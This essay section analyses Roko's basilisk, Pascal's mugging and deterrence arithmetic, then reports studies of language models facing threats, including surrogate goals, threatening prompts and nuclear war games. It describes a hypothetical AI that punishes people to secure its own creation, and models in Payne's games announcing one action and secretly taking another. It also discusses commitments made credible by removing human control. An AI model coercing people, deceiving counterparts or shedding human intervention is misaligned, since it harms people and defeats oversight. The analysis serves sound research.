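A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* imagined possible AIs bidding against one another for help. "Roko's Judge" offers helpers a reward as well as freedom from punishment. "Roko's Discounter" offers the same terms for a contribution of as little as a cent. "Roko's Benefactor" rewards helpers and punishes nobody, so decent people should prefer it. Another commenter objected that the AIs could promise anything, because none would have to keep its word. This seems right for rewards as well as punishments, because once the AI exists, rewarding people for past help gains it no more than torturing people who gave none.

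People who take the basilisk seriously reply that the opposing possibilities do not cancel out, because almost any AI with goals has some reason to want to exist, whereas an AI would need a more specific motive to punish people for creating a rival. They add that agents clever enough to bargain without communicating should also be able to agree on a common policy towards humans. The first point is somewhat persuasive, because the two probabilities are very unlikely to be exactly equal.

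However, possible AIs could all want to exist and still have different interests. Helping to create one may make another less likely to exist, and an AI that valued human welfare would have reason to oppose any agreement to torture people. It might also want to discourage people from giving in to such threats. *Roko's basilisk* suggests that even a punishing AI would have something to fear, since it could not rule out that a more powerful AI was simulating it to see whether it would torture anyone. None of these speculations is well supported, but this is mainly a problem for the argument for punishment, which depends on one of them being much more likely than the rest.

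The punisher's existence also depends on its targets, unlike that of a state threatening war, which exists whether or not its enemy gives in. If everyone who could build Roko's AI refused, it would never exist to punish them. One person's refusal does not guarantee this, because others may go ahead, and many people expect a superintelligent AI to arrive in any case. But the more certain its arrival is, the less any one person's help matters to it, and the less it gains by threatening that person. A purely selfish AI might not think a slightly earlier start worth the trouble, although Roko's benevolent one might, because it could save lives in each extra minute.

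### Pascal's mugging

LessWrong writers call a related puzzle "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to harm a huge number of people if you refuse. You think he is lying but can't be certain. However small a probability you give his story, he can name a number of victims so large that handing over the wallet seems better on average. Anyone can therefore exploit a person who reasons this way by making a large enough threat.

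The basilisk likewise relies on a very large penalty to make up for a very small probability. Its defenders on the forums object that a mugger's magic powers are arbitrary, while many people expect humans to build a powerful AI, perhaps within their own lifetimes. That difference is real, but the threat also requires the AI to have this policy, identify the right people and punish them. Each added requirement lowers the probability, even though it makes the story more vivid.

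Increasing the penalty does not necessarily make a threat stronger. If multiplying the number of victims by 1,000 makes the mugger's story at least 1,000 times less believable, the expected loss does not grow. Nobody has shown that probabilities must always fall this fast. A more direct reply to the basilisk is that a larger penalty gives people no more reason to obey unless obeying makes the punishment less likely.

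### Putting numbers into the condition

The condition for deterrence also applies to a demand for help. G is now what the target gains by not helping, p₁ is the chance of punishment if he does not help, and p₀ is the chance of the same punishment if he does. He should help only if (p₁ − p₀) × L is greater than G.

The following probabilities are purely illustrative. Each assumes that the previous conditions hold:

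- a 50 percent chance that someone builds an AI powerful enough to carry out the threat;
- a 10 percent chance that it chooses policies and cares how early it came to exist;
- a 1 percent chance that it actually punishes people who did not help, instead of relying on their belief that it would;
- a 10 percent chance that it can identify a particular person who did not help and reach him or a copy he cares about.

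Multiplying them gives a p₁ of 50 in a million. Suppose the punishment is a million times as bad as the sacrifice of helping, so that G is 1 and L is 1,000,000.

| Chance of punishment without helping | Chance of punishment after helping | Expected loss that helping avoids | Is helping worth a sacrifice of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in a million | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| 50 in a million | 49 in a million | 1 | Exactly break-even |
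| 50 in a million | 50 in a million | 0 | No |
| 50 in a million | 60 in a million | −10 | No, it adds to the danger |
| 0.005 in a million | 0 | 0.005 | No |

In the last row, the chance that the AI actually punishes people falls from 1 percent to one in a million. Yudkowsky's objection should lead us to lower it by at least this much. The chance that someone builds a powerful AI matters much less, because raising it from 50 percent to certainty only doubles p₁.

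A defender of the argument can respond to the result in the last row by supposing that the punishment is 1,000 times worse. The expected loss that helping avoids then rises to 5, and helping seems worthwhile again. If p₀ is zero, some punishment will be bad enough to produce this result, however small p₁ is. But the same change makes no difference in the third row, where the two chances are equal, and in the fourth it makes helping 1,000 times more harmful.

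The result therefore depends mostly on p₀, which the frightening versions of the argument leave out. It includes the chance that a rival AI punishes helpers, that the AI decides someone gave too little, or that it punishes people regardless of what they did. Roko later suggested that the probability of harm was about 1 in 500. In the example, that would justify a sacrifice worth up to 2,000 if p₀ were zero, but no sacrifice if p₀ were also 1 in 500.

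## How people and language models have responded to such threats

Deterrence depends on what the target expects, so a threat that nobody has made can still affect someone who believes in it. The idea that a future AI would punish people for not helping to create it has badly frightened a few people. Researchers have also tested how language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, respond to more ordinary but equally fictitious threats.

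### The reception of Roko's post

The first known case predates the post. Roko reported in 2010 that one person at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Yudkowsky's research organisation, had worried about such punishment so much that they had terrible nightmares. The person wanted to stay anonymous, so the evidence is second-hand. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* had the impression that this person felt emotions very strongly and was prone to anxiety and obsession. Roko later wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas".

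Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and its comments, and banned the topic for about five years. In an angry reply, which appears on LessWrong's wiki page about the affair, he called Roko an idiot. He said he was banning the post because he didn't want it to give people nightmares, or to give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out threats against anyone who had thought about them in enough detail.

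Yudkowsky later said on Reddit that he had never thought Roko was right. He had feared that someone might find a version of the argument that worked, and he saw no reason to leave the post up when nobody stood to benefit from reading it. He admitted that yelling at Roko had been foolish and that he should have made his disbelief clear. His original comment partly supports this account, because in it he doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more reason to do "extremely evil things", so readers could easily conclude that he took the threat seriously.

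The ban resembles one of the defences Schelling described, making the target unreachable. But deleting the post made people curious about it, and other websites began to discuss it. In 2014 the online magazine Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

In Slate, David Auerbach described LessWrong's users as "freaked out" and wrote that at least some of them accepted everything the argument required. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* objects that he never established how many, if any, believed it. LessWrong's page adds that outside critics had cited no evidence except the ban, and quotes a user, Gwern, as saying that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. The site was defending itself, and neither side offered a count. The ban also made the question harder to settle, because for years members could not discuss the argument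 there. The record supports only the conclusion that most commenters rejected the argument and a few people found it disturbing.

A later case is better documented. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group known as the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, suggested that the group had been influenced more broadly by people around them saying that AI would bring either utopia or everyone's death, which she thought was already part of the way towards a doomsday cult.

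### Fear without a threatener

These cases show that belief in a punisher can cause real distress even when no punisher exists. In Bentham's terms, apparent punishment can have an effect without any real punishment. The cases can't show how often this happens, because people who read the argument and weren't troubled by it had little reason to write about it. They also can't show that the argument would frighten someone who was neither already anxious nor surrounded by people who expected AI to decide humanity's fate.

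These cases are weaker evidence that such a threat can get its supposed author what it wants. Roko's AI wanted money and help, but the recorded responses are nightmares, regret and an attempt to stop people from discussing it. LaSota feared punishment for trying to save the world, whereas Roko had warned of punishment for not doing enough. A person who believed both threats would expect punishment either way, and so would have no reason to obey either. The best-documented change in behaviour is the ban on discussion, which Yudkowsky imposed although he rejected the argument.

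### Giving an AI something harmless to protect

Experimenters have also presented language models with threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* does this to test surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is something harmless that an owner makes an agent care about, to draw threats away from anything the owner values.

Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that makes such decisions for him, and he has made it care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and she is as likely to get her way as before. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses the same $100, but Bob's business is unharmed.

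Alice may still choose the advertisements even if she believes that the agent cares about burning money, because the two threats serve her equally well. Bob could make his agent a little less likely to give in to ordinary threats, but this might backfire if the threatener ignored the surrogate goal. The scheme is also designed for extortionists, who want the concession, and would not satisfy a retributive threatener, who wants Bob to suffer.

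The researchers tried four ways of giving this goal to models of the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation:

- They explained the idea in the prompt, the text given to the model, and told it to adopt the goal.
- They fine-tuned a model, meaning that they trained it further on examples, so that it would answer threats to burn money as it answered ordinary threats.
- They split the task into three separate queries. The first asked whether a text contained a threat to burn money, the second turned any such threat into an ordinary one, and the third asked for a response to the new version. The model therefore chose its response without seeing that the real threat was harmless.
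- They used the same three queries, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

For the tests, the researchers used 101 scenarios that GPT-4 drafted and they corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the alternative version, it threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each version. They wanted the model to give in equally often to both threats, however often that was.

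Fine-tuning and the three-query method came close to this, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-query method had the fewest side effects. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. In these, the three-query method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The three-query method worked badly with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

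In the preliminary trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, while others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Under the condition for deterrence, a threat to bake unpleasant bread should have no effect, because the target loses nothing if the threatener carries it out. The researchers suggest that pointless threats are rare in the text that models learn from. Someone who threatens to bake nine very salty loaves usually has a reason to think that the other person would mind. The researchers rewrote their prompts to make the models' responses more varied and to discourage the models from giving in to pointless threats, so the main results don't show how often a model would give in without such instructions.

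### Threatening a model for better answers

Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, tested whether threats make language models answer questions more accurately. They asked four inexpensive models 570 multiple-choice questions, ten from each of 57 subjects, in seven tones, from fawning to threatening. One threat was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you". They ran the whole set ten times. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for three of the tones.

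| Model | Neutral | Threatening | Fawning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 64.2 | 60.5 |

Threats made three of the models less accurate, in one case by 11 percentage points. The fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved by 1.3 points, which is seven or eight more correct answers out of 570. All four differences were statistically significant. But all ten runs used the same questions, so the results might differ with new ones.

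The changes may have little to do with fear of punishment. Some of the threatening prompts were also insulting, so the test can't separate the effect of threats from that of insults. Flattery lowered Flash Lite's score even more than threats did, and very polite requests raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.6 points. It seems more likely that irrelevant text of any kind can change a model's answers. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that hostile prompts may lead some models to reason for longer and others to spend effort on safety checks, but they call this explanation speculative.

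### Nuclear threats between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models a history with their opponent and the chance to retaliate, which a model answering a single question lacks. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced what they meant to do and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

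Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear moves, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes, and after 18 percent of those at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike. The few successes came from players that had already shown they would follow through. At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

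The rules may explain much of this. On each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that backed down after a nuclear threat could therefore expect to lose territory, whereas real leaders would also have to consider how many of their citizens might die. The game also ended once one side had won, so the loser never had to decide whether to retaliate when it had nothing to gain.

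Payne also describes a "credibility trap", in which players that believe each other's threats escalate faster. His main example is a game between two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, went nuclear on the fourth turn and finished on the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 that also found each other highly credible played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini, with little credibility, went nuclear on the first turn. With one game for each pairing, the evidence for a trap is weak. The outcomes probably depended more on what each player expected its opponent to do than on how firmly it expected it.

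The games with a deadline are more informative about reputation. GPT-5.2 usually held back when there was no deadline, and it lost all four such games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns, often doing less than it had announced. Gemini cited this record when it predicted a conventional attack on the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a broad nuclear campaign, which the game's random accident rule turned into all-out war. An ordinary chain store's early record is also a poor guide to its last move, but for the opposite reason. The store stops fighting as the end approaches, whereas GPT-5.2 escalated because holding back at the deadline meant certain defeat.

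Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently.

### Machines that can bind themselves

None of these experiments tests a superintelligent punisher. The surrogate goal and tone experiments used models only as targets, and the threats were only text in a prompt. Payne's models could carry out their threats, but only inside a game, against opponents of similar ability that existed at the same time. We also can't infer from a model's response to a threat whether a far more capable AI would punish people for something they did before it existed.

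*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* raises a nearer concern, that credible commitments by AI agents could encourage ordinary extortion and brinkmanship. Someone who controlled AI weapons, for example, might credibly make a threat that depended on a long and complicated list of demands. At present, such a threat would be hard to state precisely and harder to enforce.

The report also notes that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions to AI agents. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because the systems reduce human control.
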